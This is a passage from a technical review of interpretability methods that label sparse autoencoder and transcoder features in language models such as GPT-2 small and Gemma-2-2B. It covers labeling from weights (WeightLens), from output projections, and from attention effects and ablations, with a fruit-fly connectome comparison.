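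Many of the strongest passages fit this description, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. The feature responds to a wider range of local context than the guess covered. The researchers say they might have anticipated this from the heavy involvement of attention heads. They also found that links through attention heads were generally harder to interpret than links at the same token.

One cause of this failure also affects labels based on activation examples. In the studies described in detail, the researchers started from prompts on which the feature fired strongly, so their guesses describe its strongest activations. A blind study could also trace prompts on which the feature fires weakly, just as the usual labeling procedure includes weaker passages.

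Nine studies are too few to estimate a success rate: with five successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 86%. All nine features came from one layer of a small model, and de-embeddings, which the analysts relied on heavily, have been far less useful on a larger one. The analysts had developed the method and graded their own guesses. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that they present only a few qualitative case studies and that more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

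Still, the studies show that a person can sometimes identify a feature without reading any text on which it fires, if they can use its activity on real prompts to choose which connections to follow. The studies don't test whether the weights alone would be enough. The restricted version comes closer to testing this, but its analysts also used contributions on particular prompts to choose which paths to examine.

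### Years in, later years out

The blind studies used only a feature's input connections. Dunefsky and colleagues used both input and output connections for the greater-than task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year.

They ran the model on 100 versions of this prompt, one for each two-digit ending of the first year, and looked for the MLP layer 10 features whose activations varied most across the versions. A feature that fires equally for every year can't make the answer depend on the year. For the three features that varied most, they compared two sets of scores for the 100 two-digit numbers.

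The input-side scores measure how strongly each number drives the feature through head 1 of layer 9. The researchers took the ten layer 0 features with the strongest fixed links through this head. For each number, they multiplied its de-embedding score for each of the ten features by the strength of that feature's link and added the results. For example, if there were only two layer 0 features, with link strengths of 2 and 1, and the number 37 had de-embedding scores of 3 and 4 for them, its total would be 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.

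The output scores are the feature's effects on the logit of each number. Consistent with the input scores, the feature raises the logits of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the layer works at least approximately through a small set of features that each fire on years in a certain range and promote the years after it. The input scores alone would support only the label "years in a certain range", and the output scores alone would not show when the feature fires.

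This analysis wasn't blind, since other researchers had already shown that MLP layer 10 was important for the task. The known answer makes the task useful for checking a method, which is why *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses it to test cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. A method that recovers a known mechanism may still fail to find an unknown one, and the blind studies are better evidence of whether it can.

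Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether the features account for the model's behaviour. They kept only the layer 10 features with the highest variance, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability of later years minus the probability of all other years. They did the same with the layer's neurons. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, though never all of it, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

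Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature, feature 5315, was added. This feature raises the logits of all two-digit numbers by about the same amount. The researchers suggest that this flat effect might explain the drop, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their measure depends only on the differences between those logits and adding the same amount to each would leave it unchanged. The drop must come from small differences in how much the feature raises each logit or from its effect on later steps. For example, a large addition to the residual stream makes the model scale down everything else in it before computing the logits, which would shrink the differences the other features created.

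## How can a feature take its label from earlier features?

In the blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues called a layer 6 feature a surname detector because layer 0 features for name endings and English surnames fed into it. They knew what the layer 0 features meant from their de-embeddings. WeightLens, a method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues published in 2025, also uses earlier features to label later ones, but does so automatically for every feature in a model. It needs the weights of the model and its transcoders, but no text corpus and no second language model to write the labels. Each label lists tokens that make the feature fire, and sometimes also tokens the feature promotes in the output.

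### The procedure

WeightLens starts at the first layer and works upward, so by the time it reaches a feature, it has already tried to label everything that could feed into it. For each feature it takes four steps:

1. It computes the feature's de-embedding and its logit projection and keeps the outliers in each. Outliers in the de-embedding become candidates for the input part of the label, and outliers in the logit projection make up the output part.
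2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in all earlier layers, picks out the outliers, and adds the tokens in those features' labels to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and throws out the ones that don't make the feature fire.
4. It merges different forms of one word into a single entry.

WeightLens defines an outlier by its z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average of its list:

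z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The z-score threshold for tokens is 4 in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. For upstream features it is 3. If the scores in a de-embedding have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a token with a score of 2.1 has a z-score of 4.2, which makes it a candidate in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

Some outliers will appear by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would exceed a z-score of 4, and about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would exceed 4.5. The threshold for features is only 3, so far more would pass by chance. With 16,384 features per layer, about 22 would pass in each earlier layer, or more than 400 in total for a feature in layer 20. Real weights don't follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures are rough, but they show why the method can't stop after the second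 step.

The test in the third step is strict enough to remove nearly all of a few hundred stray candidates. In the first eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, between 70 and 88 features fire on an average token, so a random token has about one chance in 200 of firing a given feature. In layer 12, where only six features fire on average, the chance is about one in 2,700. The test can't check the output part of the label, because running the model on a token shows whether the token fires the feature, not what the feature promotes. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore treat the output part as optional.

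They also tried having a language model, GPT-4o mini, turn the token lists into a sentence. The prompt includes an example with the activating tokens "on" and "pada" (Indonesian for "on") and the promoted token "behalf". The desired answer is the token "on" in the phrase "on behalf of". The sentences scored about as well as the plain lists, so using the language model is optional.

### Two features for "all"

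WeightLens assumes that a connection in the weights reflects a meaningful relationship only if it is an outlier. It also assumes that if a token has strong support in the weights and is really part of the feature's behaviour, the feature should fire on it in any context, or with no context at all.

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which fires on variants of the word "all", shows why the procedure needs upstream features. Its de-embedding does not reveal what it detects. The tokens with the strongest scores include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates the feature when the model processes them. In GPT-2, the same kind of list was enough to suggest that a feature detects Polish surnames.

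The virtual weights explain the feature better. They link it very strongly to a layer 18 feature, which is also numbered 8684 in its own layer's dictionary. The top tokens in the layer 18 feature's de-embedding are "All", "all" and "ALL", and it does fire on these words. The layer 20 feature inherits these tokens and keeps them after the test, while "Penh" and the others are removed.

To check whether such links also matter when the model processes text, Golimblevskaia and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how much each contributed to the others. Two strong links from the weights, to the layer 18 feature and to feature 4888 in layer 16, also appeared in the graph. The layer 18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature. The layer 18 feature's largest input was 60.67, directly from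 the embedding of "all", and its next largest was 8.39, from a layer 0 feature that also stands out in its weights.

The largest single contribution to the layer 20 feature in the graph, 8.91, came from the embedding of "all", although "all" is not among the top tokens of the feature's de-embedding. This probably has two causes. The graph counts what travels from the embedding through attention heads, which the plain dot product omits. It also includes only tokens in the prompt, so "Penh" can't contribute, however strong its link to the feature.

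This is decent evidence that some outlier links matter in use, but it comes from one feature on one prompt, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the links would show up in every text containing "all". The case also shows that being an outlier is not enough to make a link matter, since "Penh" was an outlier too. It doesn't test whether weaker links can be safely ignored. The GPT-2 feature for the participle "caught" gives some reason to doubt that they can, since it barely fired without the word "was", even though the contributions from "was" were weak.

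### When the test rejects the right tokens

The second assumption fails for feature 9607 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia's label, based on passages that activate the feature, is "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing charts. A layer 2 feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted" contributes strongly to it, which makes sense for a feature that responds to plotting code. But the layer 3 feature doesn't fire when the model runs on "plots" alone, and WeightLens discards the token.

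Another token, "receptor", survives. It has a strong direct link to the feature, activates the feature by itself, and often occurs in the passages that activate the feature most. The WeightLens label therefore includes "receptor" but not the plots, and Neuronpedia's label does the reverse, so each correctly describes part of what the feature does.

A feature that needs two things, such as the word "plots" and some surrounding code, will always fail a test on single tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that the weights alone aren't enough to tell whether a rejected link is meaningless or only needs a context. A label that leaves out links of the second kind still matches many texts that activate the feature, but misses others.

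Feature 199 in layer 21 shows the test working as intended. It fires mainly on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially larvae. Its strongest upstream links include an unrelated feature for questions and FAQ-style text, and several features whose tokens mix related and unrelated words. Unrelated features can have strong links because thousands of features share the same few dimensions. Someone reading only the list of links would have trouble deciding what to believe. Running the model on each token removes much of the unrelated material.

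The test has two further weaknesses. First, it checks only whether a feature fires, not how strongly, so even the faint response of the "caught" feature to "He caught the ball" would count as a pass. Second, a token tested alone is also the first token of its text, unless something is put before it. In a 2025 overview of research on circuits, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the first token's vector is unusually large in GPT-2. They put an extra token at the start of every prompt to stop this from distorting their measurements. A feature could therefore respond differently to a word at the start of a text than to the same word in the middle of a sentence.

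### How many features get a label

WeightLens finds at least one validated input token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A feature can count toward these percentages even if its label is incomplete. For example, the layer 3 feature for plotting code presumably counts because it has a validated token, "receptor".

Coverage also depends on depth. In Gemma and Llama, it is high in the early layers, where many features respond to particular tokens, and drops in the middle layers. Gemma's layer 12 is the hardest to label from weights. Most of its features are very specific and fire only in certain contexts, even though few are active at a time, which usually makes features easier to interpret. Coverage partly recovers in later layers. Many features in Gemma's layer 21 fire on one word and promote the word that usually follows it, as in "apologize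 for" or "will be", so a list of tokens describes them well. In GPT-2, coverage does not drop in the middle layers.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 does not, are a likely cause. These encode word order by rotating the vectors that an attention head compares to determine which tokens it attends to, which adds nonlinear steps. They don't test this idea, and the models also differ in other ways. For example, GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma-2-2B has 26, and a different group trained each of the three sets of transcoders. Position may also matter, if GPT-2's high coverage comes partly from its unusual first token.

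Other measurements suggest that the dip has more to do with the features than with reading weights. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language model trained to explain SAE features from their activations, and the model's scores also fall at the layer halfway through the network. In Gemma, Neuronpedia's labels are also worse for features that WeightLens can't label.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far back in a text the tokens that make a neuron fire are. The study took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 passages on which each was most active, and calculated how much every earlier token contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Neurons are not transcoder features, but if transcoder features depend on distant tokens to a similar degree, a list of single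 tokens can describe few of them beyond the early layers. That would explain the drop in the middle, though not the partial recovery near the end.

### Sentences in place of tokens

WeightLens leaves about two thirds of Gemma's features without a label. Many of them might be easier to describe if the labels of earlier features were sentences. Suppose a feature fires only when an earlier feature for "a bracket is open" and another for "a year has just appeared" are both active. No single token would activate it, so WeightLens would not label it. A language model that read the two labels could guess that the feature detects citations.

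Sentence labels, however, are harder to check than token lists. One forward pass is enough to check whether "all" belongs in a token list. To check "detects citations", somebody has to write texts that fit it and texts that don't, run the model on both, and judge how well the activations match the label. In practice another language model does most of this work, and it can make mistakes.

Several recent systems automate the labeling of attribution graphs and come close to labeling features from earlier features, but they don't do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents one such system for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features in the graph into named groups, and assigns the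 remaining features to groups in batches. A final pass merges and drops groups. Annotating a small graph this way costs about five cents, while a full annotation by hand takes a researcher one to two hours.

Patel and colleagues tested the system on 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model can answer by first recalling Texas. The system formed a group for this middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its activation raised it, so these groups contributed to the model's answers.

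The groups also did well on an automated test in which a language model picks a group's member out of ten feature descriptions. The model chose correctly 81% of the time with groups made by GPT-5 mini (limited to the top 50 features) and 67% with groups made by people. These scores are weak evidence that the labels are true, because GPT-5 mini made its groups by comparing the same kind of descriptions that the test uses.

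The system uses the connections between features to choose which ones enter the graph, but not to label them. Patel and colleagues name this as a limitation, and note that labeling also ignores each feature's layer and position in the text. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier work had found.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how strongly they fire on related prompts that a language model writes.

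ADAG uses connections, but only those between neurons and tokens. For each neuron in a graph, it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next word. It groups neurons with similar results, and language models then describe what activates each group and what the group promotes. Another model predicts the contributions from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured contributions.

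On eight groups from the Dallas task, ADAG's descriptions of the inputs scored about the same as human ones on average (0.774 against 0.779), and its descriptions of the outputs scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favors ADAG because it writes several candidates and keeps the one with the best score. ADAG does not use the label of one intermediate feature to label another. Lindsey and colleagues listed as an open question how well language models can interpret an attribution graph, and the work on these systems does not answer it for labels derived from other features' labels.

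### A trial on the fruit fly

The closest test of the idea comes from neuroscience. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons of roughly 9,000 types, but experiments have established the function of only a few hundred of them. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, asked a language model to work out each type's function from its connections and what is known about the types around it.

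The model receives a list of the types directly connected to the one in question, with the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits. It also receives estimates of indirect influence, made by multiplying the connection strengths along each path, and short descriptions of the types whose function is known. If the type in question has a known function, Yin and Cardona leave that function out.

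They checked the answers on 488 types with known functions. A separate model turned each description into a vector, so that similar texts had similar vectors. The inferred description of a type was usually closer to its published description than to those of other types, by a median of 0.088 in cosine similarity. When a program and human experts each summarized the literature on the same type, the gap was 0.125. The two figures come from different sets of types, but the inferences seem to have captured a good part of what this measure can detect.

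A language model might have learned about these neurons during training and recalled the answer. Yin and Cardona tested this by removing the descriptions of the known types and replacing the neighbours' names with dummy names, while leaving the name of the type in question. The match got worse for 77% of the types, so recall from that name alone can't explain most of the result. When they replaced every name and kept the descriptions, the scores changed much less, so the model relied mostly on those descriptions.

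They also found one relevant study published after the language model came out. It reported that a visual cell type called LoVPN responds more strongly to light after the fly's antennae are removed. The model had inferred that this type amplifies visual signals only when there is little input from other senses, and had named an inhibitory input that the study also examined. The match is impressive, but it is only one example.

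These results show that descriptions of neighbours can carry information about a unit in a network. They may carry less in a language model, because most feature labels are another language model's summary of a few passages, while the fly descriptions come from experiments on living animals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), human reviewers examined 100 explanations that had scored zero when a judge model compared them with existing feature labels, and they blamed a poor existing label for 43.5% of these failures. This figure is not an estimate of the share of bad labels overall, because the sample contains only failures, but a pipeline that builds labels from existing ones would also carry over their errors.

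### How a wrong label spreads

If WeightLens skipped its third step, the layer 21 feature for insects would get a label that mixes larvae with FAQ pages. Any feature in layers 22 to 25 with a strong link to it would inherit both topics and add unrelated tokens from its own stray links. If each step replaced a fifth of the correct tokens with wrong ones, 80% of a label's tokens would be right after one step, 64% after two and about a third after five. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that unvalidated noise would compound in this way, especially in the middle layers, where the weights are noisiest.

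The forward pass stops most such errors where they arise, because a token enters a feature's label only if it activates that feature. But the forward pass can't restore a token that an earlier test removed. The layer 3 feature for plotting code passes on "receptor" but not "plots". A later feature that depends on it for plotting code would get "receptor" as a candidate, which would probably fail the test. The later feature could still get "plots" directly from the layer 2 feature, since WeightLens searches every earlier layer, but only if that link is itself an outlier. A feature with no label passes on no tokens. Late features in Gemma that depend mainly on the middle layers may therefore have few candidates, which could be one reason coverage in the late layers never returns to its early level.

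When labels are sentences, a mistake can spread further before anyone notices. Kim and colleagues' experts judged only about half of the features in one SAE to be well explained. If half of all labels were reliable and the errors were independent, a feature with five labeled neighbours would have about a 3% chance that all five labels were right. A language model might spot one wrong label if the other four agree. But if it includes the mistake in the new label it writes, that label is used to explain the next feature with nothing to mark the error.

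When Yin and Cardona infer the function of a cell type, they give the language model only functions that experiments have established, so an error in one inference does not carry over to the next. A later step uses these inferences to work out what whole circuits do, and errors could still spread there. Following the first step's rule for a language model's features would mean passing on only labels that have survived a test on the model being explained. Most features in the middle layers would then have few labels to draw on until someone had tested the labels of the features that feed into them.

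## What do a feature's effects on later parts of the model say about it?

WeightLens adds promoted tokens to some of its labels but can't test them. Researchers have studied a feature's effects on output tokens, attention heads and later features to find out what it does once it fires. Output tokens are the easiest of these to turn into a label because they are already text.

### Labels from output tokens

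Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two methods. VocabProj computes a feature's logit projection, but first normalizes the decoder vector v, as the model normalizes the residual stream just before it computes the logits:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

The list w has one score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a sentence about their common theme. Its prompt includes an instruction to ignore stray symbols and programming jargon.

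TokenChange measures a feature's effect on the output by running the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues record the logits at every position in 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. They run the same passages again with the feature's activation held at a high value, then average the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages. GPT-4o mini writes a label for the feature from the 20 tokens at each end of the list, ranked by average change.

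VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication and no text, but it covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. TokenChange also captures effects that pass through later layers. However, it measures them on random text, where the feature would usually be off, with the feature set to an activation it may rarely reach.

The researchers estimate that labeling every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B from activating passages, even with a small sample of text, takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

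They share two limits. A token list can't describe a feature that tracks something like position in a sentence, because such a feature has no natural tokens to promote. The pipeline also doesn't distinguish promoted tokens from suppressed ones, so a feature that suppresses "war" could get the same label as one that promotes it.

### When the input and the output differ

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the study, reports that feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B activates most on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and promotes "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The two lists have different topics, but together they suggest that the feature fires on events and promotes the second half of phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day".

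Neither automatic label describes this role. The label from activating passages is about political events and milestones, and the VocabProj label is about units of time, with a guess that the feature relates to scheduling.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features from Gemma-2-2B by hand. In 41 cases, the labels were similar. In 23, they covered different aspects that combined into a fuller description, as with the feature for events. In another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in 13 the labels had no clear relation. The comparison included only features whose labels had both passed an automatic test, so the shares may be different for features in general.

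Two labels for the same feature can also seem unrelated because the explainer model made a mistake. The activating passages for feature 1450 in layer 19 mention notable places and organizations. VocabProj's label is about self-reflection, purpose and generalization in literature or philosophy, and TokenChange's label mentions the term "general". The feature may promote "General" in names such as "General Electric", and GPT-4o mini may have wrongly inferred a philosophical theme from a list of forms of one word.

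### Features that only looked dead

In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are dead, meaning that no text in the sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2-2B, using about 1,600 prompts for each. Gemini wrote 150 of these as sentences that fit the feature's output labels. The other 1,450 were random combinations of tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists.

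Prompts activated 491 of the features from residual stream SAEs (62%) and 85 of those from MLP SAEs (9.1%). For 423 of these 576 features, the successful prompt was a single token from the lists, placed after the beginning-of-text marker. Many features may therefore have seemed dead only because the sample was too small. The researchers describe Neuronpedia's sample as 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the sample probably misses many of the rare ones.

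The gap between the two kinds of SAE probably arises because Gemma uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to compute logits (tied embeddings). If a feature strongly promotes a token, that token's embedding points roughly along the feature's decoder vector. The feature's encoder vector often points in a similar direction, so the token tends to activate the feature. This applies to SAEs that read the residual stream, which contains the embedding, but an SAE trained on an MLP layer's output doesn't read the embedding directly.

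One revived feature, number 64628 in layer 23, promotes tokens about games and players. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it made the model write about games. Both results fit the VocabProj label. The overall counts are weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a feature had about 1,600 chances to fire, any activation counted, and the researchers don't report a control with randomly chosen tokens.

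### How many features have a coherent token list?

Every logit projection has a top ten, including that of a feature whose effect has little to do with particular tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the top tokens belong together. They studied residual stream SAEs in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and projected each feature's vectors in four ways. The embedding side and the unembedding side are the de-embedding and the logit projection. The other two projections use the attention heads of the next layer:

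- **Query:** the decoder vector times the query matrix of each head in the next layer, which gives the feature's effect on what its token looks for.
- **Key:** the decoder vector times the key matrix of each head in the next layer, which gives the feature's effect on how much attention its token attracts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tried the embedding side and dropped it because its labels scored lower. Liu and Deng kept it because a feature may be readable on only one side.

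They put each token list through three tests:

- **Spelling:** the ten top tokens should be similar as strings. For two tokens, the similarity is 1 minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
- **Embedding similarity:** the embeddings of the ten tokens should point in similar directions, measured by their average cosine similarity.
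- **Concentration:** a few tokens should dominate. A softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of those shares should be low.

For example, "week" becomes "weekend" with three added letters, so their spelling similarity is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The five time words from the feature for events average only about 0.12 over all ten pairs. This is below the cutoff of 0.157 for Gemma-2-2B, so these words would fail the spelling test even though they are clearly related. The feature's full top ten may score higher if it includes variants such as "weeks" and "Week". The tests favour features that promote many forms of one word, like a Gemma-2-9B feature for "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". More loosely related words can still pass, such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

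A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three tests. On the unembedding side, an average of 24% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each test. With looser cutoffs, at the 25th percentile of strictness, 50% of Gemma-2-2B's features would pass. With stricter ones, at the 75th, 10% would. The 24% figure therefore can't show how many features are meaningful.

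The cutoffs also differ between models. The entropy cutoff for Gemma-2-9B is 0.55, a little less than the entropy of two equally weighted tokens. For Llama it is 2.91, about the entropy of 18 equally weighted tokens. On the embedding side, the cutoffs are within 0.01 of the highest possible value, so almost any list that is even slightly peaked can pass.

Comparisons between layers of one model are more reliable. When Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs over the range above, the ranking of layers by pass rate on the unembedding side barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95.

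They also had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge whether the top five tokens of a feature shared one meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the tests (average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But they gave it only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, leaving out those that passed one or two, where disagreement is most likely.

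### Early and late features

In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. WeightLens's coverage of Gemma-2-2B follows a similar pattern, although it labels transcoder features by a different method. The embedding side shows almost the same pattern, which is expected because the embeddings are tied and a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are similar. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.8, though it falls to about 0.55 in early layers.

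Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its SAE features have less similar encoder and decoder vectors. The pass rate on the unembedding side climbs from near zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last, while the rate on the embedding side starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model. The two rates cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%. Liu and Deng conclude that early features specialize in recognizing input tokens and late features in predicting output tokens.

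Llama's split suggests another explanation for the left arm of Gemma's U. If an early Gemma feature fires on "trust" and writes in much the same direction as it reads, tied embeddings would put "trust" near the top of its logit projection, even if the feature only detects the word. Many early Gemma features that seem to predict a word may therefore only recognize it.

### Query specialists and key hubs

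The middle layers have the fewest coherent token lists, but their features still do something. Liu and Deng looked for an effect on attention.

An attention head computes a query and a key from the residual stream at each token. The query represents the information sought at that token, and the key represents the information available there. The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores for each query into attention weights that add up to 1. An active feature's decoder vector is part of the residual stream, so the feature changes both the query and the key at its position.

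For each head in the next layer, Liu and Deng computed the attention score between every pair of features, with one as the query and the other as the key. They applied the softmax as if all the features in the dictionary were competing for attention. A *query specialist* is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. A *key hub* is a feature that, in at least one head, receives on average more than 25% of the attention of each of the ten features that attend to it most.

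Query specialists make up 40% of the features in Gemma-2-2B, 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama. Key hubs are much rarer, at 2.9%, 6.2% and 0.9%.

These shares also depend on an artificial setup in which all the key features in the dictionary compete for attention at once. Suppose a query feature has a score of 9 with one key feature and 0 with all the others. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that key would get about 33% of the attention. Liu and Deng note that perhaps only a few hundred features are active in real text, and against 299 others the same key would get 96%. Llama's dictionary is twice as large as Gemma's, so each key has more competitors. A larger dictionary may also split one role among several features, each with only part of the score. So Llama's low figures may not mean that fewer of its features affect attention.

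The results partly reflect how attention is arranged in each model. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches the way the model alternates between attention to a nearby window and attention to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate like this, and the pattern is absent.

A list of tokens can't describe this kind of role. For example, a feature might fire on any token that comes right after "Aunt" and make that token's key more attractive to a head that copies names. In the text where the narrator has already mentioned Aunt Sally, this feature helps the model predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt", and in another text it might help the model predict "Ruth". Neither name needs to appear in the feature's logit projection, because the feature only marks the position and the head copies whatever name is there. A feature on the second "Aunt" that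 changes the query would also help the model predict different names in different texts.

Some features have both a semantic role and an effect on attention. In Gemma, semantic features tend to have lower attention scores than other features, but the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, semantic features can instead have higher scores. A token label for a feature with both roles can be correct but omit its effect on attention.

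Liu and Deng's categories are not labels either. A reader can't learn from "query specialist" what the feature makes its token look for. They might learn this from the labels of the ten features that receive most of the feature's attention, but Liu and Deng don't use those labels this way.

### Switching the features off

Liu and Deng checked the predictions by ablation. They took up to 100 features of each kind per layer in several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and set each feature's activation to zero on the passage that activates it most. They paired each feature with a control from the same layer that fires on the same token, has a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fails the tests for that role. The table gives the range of the medians across layers.

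| Features switched off | Effect measured | Median effect | Median effect of control | Pairs in which the effect was larger than the control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Change in the logit of the feature's top token | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 88 to 100% |
| Query specialists | Change in the head's attention pattern (KL divergence) | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 93 to 100% |
| Key hubs | Change in average attention from later tokens | 0.0001 to 0.0029 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 | 88 to 98% |

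KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Query specialists typically had 43 to 2,161 times the control's effect, depending on the layer, and key hubs had 9 to 37 times. A key hub's absolute effect is small, at most about 0.3 percentage points of attention. This is an average over typically 50 to 80 later tokens, so the effect on a few of them could be much larger.

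Liu and Deng match the controls to the tested feature by the length of the decoder vector but not by activation, although ablation removes the product of the two. The tested feature is at its peak activation, while the control is only a feature that fires on the same token. If the tested feature has an activation of 60 and the control an activation of 5, ablating the tested feature removes 12 times as much from the residual stream. This difference could account for some of the gap in every row of the table.

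The logit test also favours the semantic features because it measures the change in the semantic features' own top token, which the controls have no particular reason to affect. Liu and Deng partly address this by measuring the change in the probabilities of all tokens. Semantic features again had a much larger effect, with medians of 0.016 to 0.38, against 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls. The results are good evidence that the chosen features affect the outputs and attention heads that their weights point to, but weaker evidence that other features have little effect.

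Ablation can't test the embedding side, because it removes what a feature writes and leaves open what makes it fire.

### Effects that pass through later layers

A feature can raise a token's logit through later features without writing in that token's direction itself. In the toy model used earlier, feature A has the decoder vector (2, 0, 1) and fires at 4, which makes the later feature D fire at 4. Suppose D's decoder vector is (0, 2, 0) and the unembedding vector for "Austin" is (0, 1, 0). A's direct effect on the logit of "Austin" is zero, so nothing in A's logit projection points to the word. But D adds 4 × 2 = 8 to that logit, and since D fires only because of A, switching off A would lower the logit by 8.

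Unlike a virtual weight, this indirect effect has no fixed size. If feature B is also active and keeps D below its threshold, A has no effect on "Austin".

According to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), direct attribution to the logits explains early layers less well because it misses features' indirect effects through later features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj's labels poorly match the effects of steering in early layers and improve with depth. Indirect effects may also explain why so few early Llama features have a coherent list of promoted tokens. Those features could strongly affect the output indirectly, and the projection would not show it.

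Some effects also appear at later tokens. A feature's logit projection describes its influence only on the token right after the one on which it fires. Relying on the projection alone assumes that later effects don't matter, the kind of assumption Arora and colleagues call "locality bias". They used gradients, which also follow indirect paths, to measure how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the score of the correct next token. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron with the largest contribution was on a token earlier than the one right before the prediction.

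Patel and colleagues found transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B that may have part of their effect several words later. Given "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model predicted "Fork". Several features related to rivers and streams were active, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning. The example is one of two that they singled out from 1,000 graphs, so it doesn't show how common such effects are.

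### Labels from downstream features

A label could cover some of these indirect effects by naming the later features that a feature drives. If feature D already had the label "say Austin", the strong link from A to D would connect A to Austin even though A's logit projection doesn't. Patel and colleagues already have GPT-5 mini describe some features as "say X", based partly on the tokens those features promote. A program could therefore label the features in the last layers from their logit projections and then work backwards, the reverse of WeightLens's order.

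So far, researchers have used downstream links mostly by hand, as they did for the curve detectors in *Zoom In* and the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither ADAG nor Patel and colleagues' system labels a feature using the labels of its downstream features.

A program that labeled features by their downstream links would have trouble checking its labels. WeightLens can test an input token with one run of the model. To test a downstream link, a program has to find a text on which both features fire, switch off the earlier one, and check whether the later one weakens. One text may not be enough, because the later feature might depend on the earlier one in some texts and fire without it in others. Searching for suitable texts would also bring back some of the work that reading the weights avoids.

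The middle layers would be a problem in this direction too, because labels there are scarce whether a program starts from the first layer or the last. Finding links through attention would need a wider search than Liu and Deng's, which covers only the next layer. They acknowledge that their method would miss a feature that stayed in the residual stream and mainly affected attention heads two or more layers later.

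## Why do some strong connections mean nothing?

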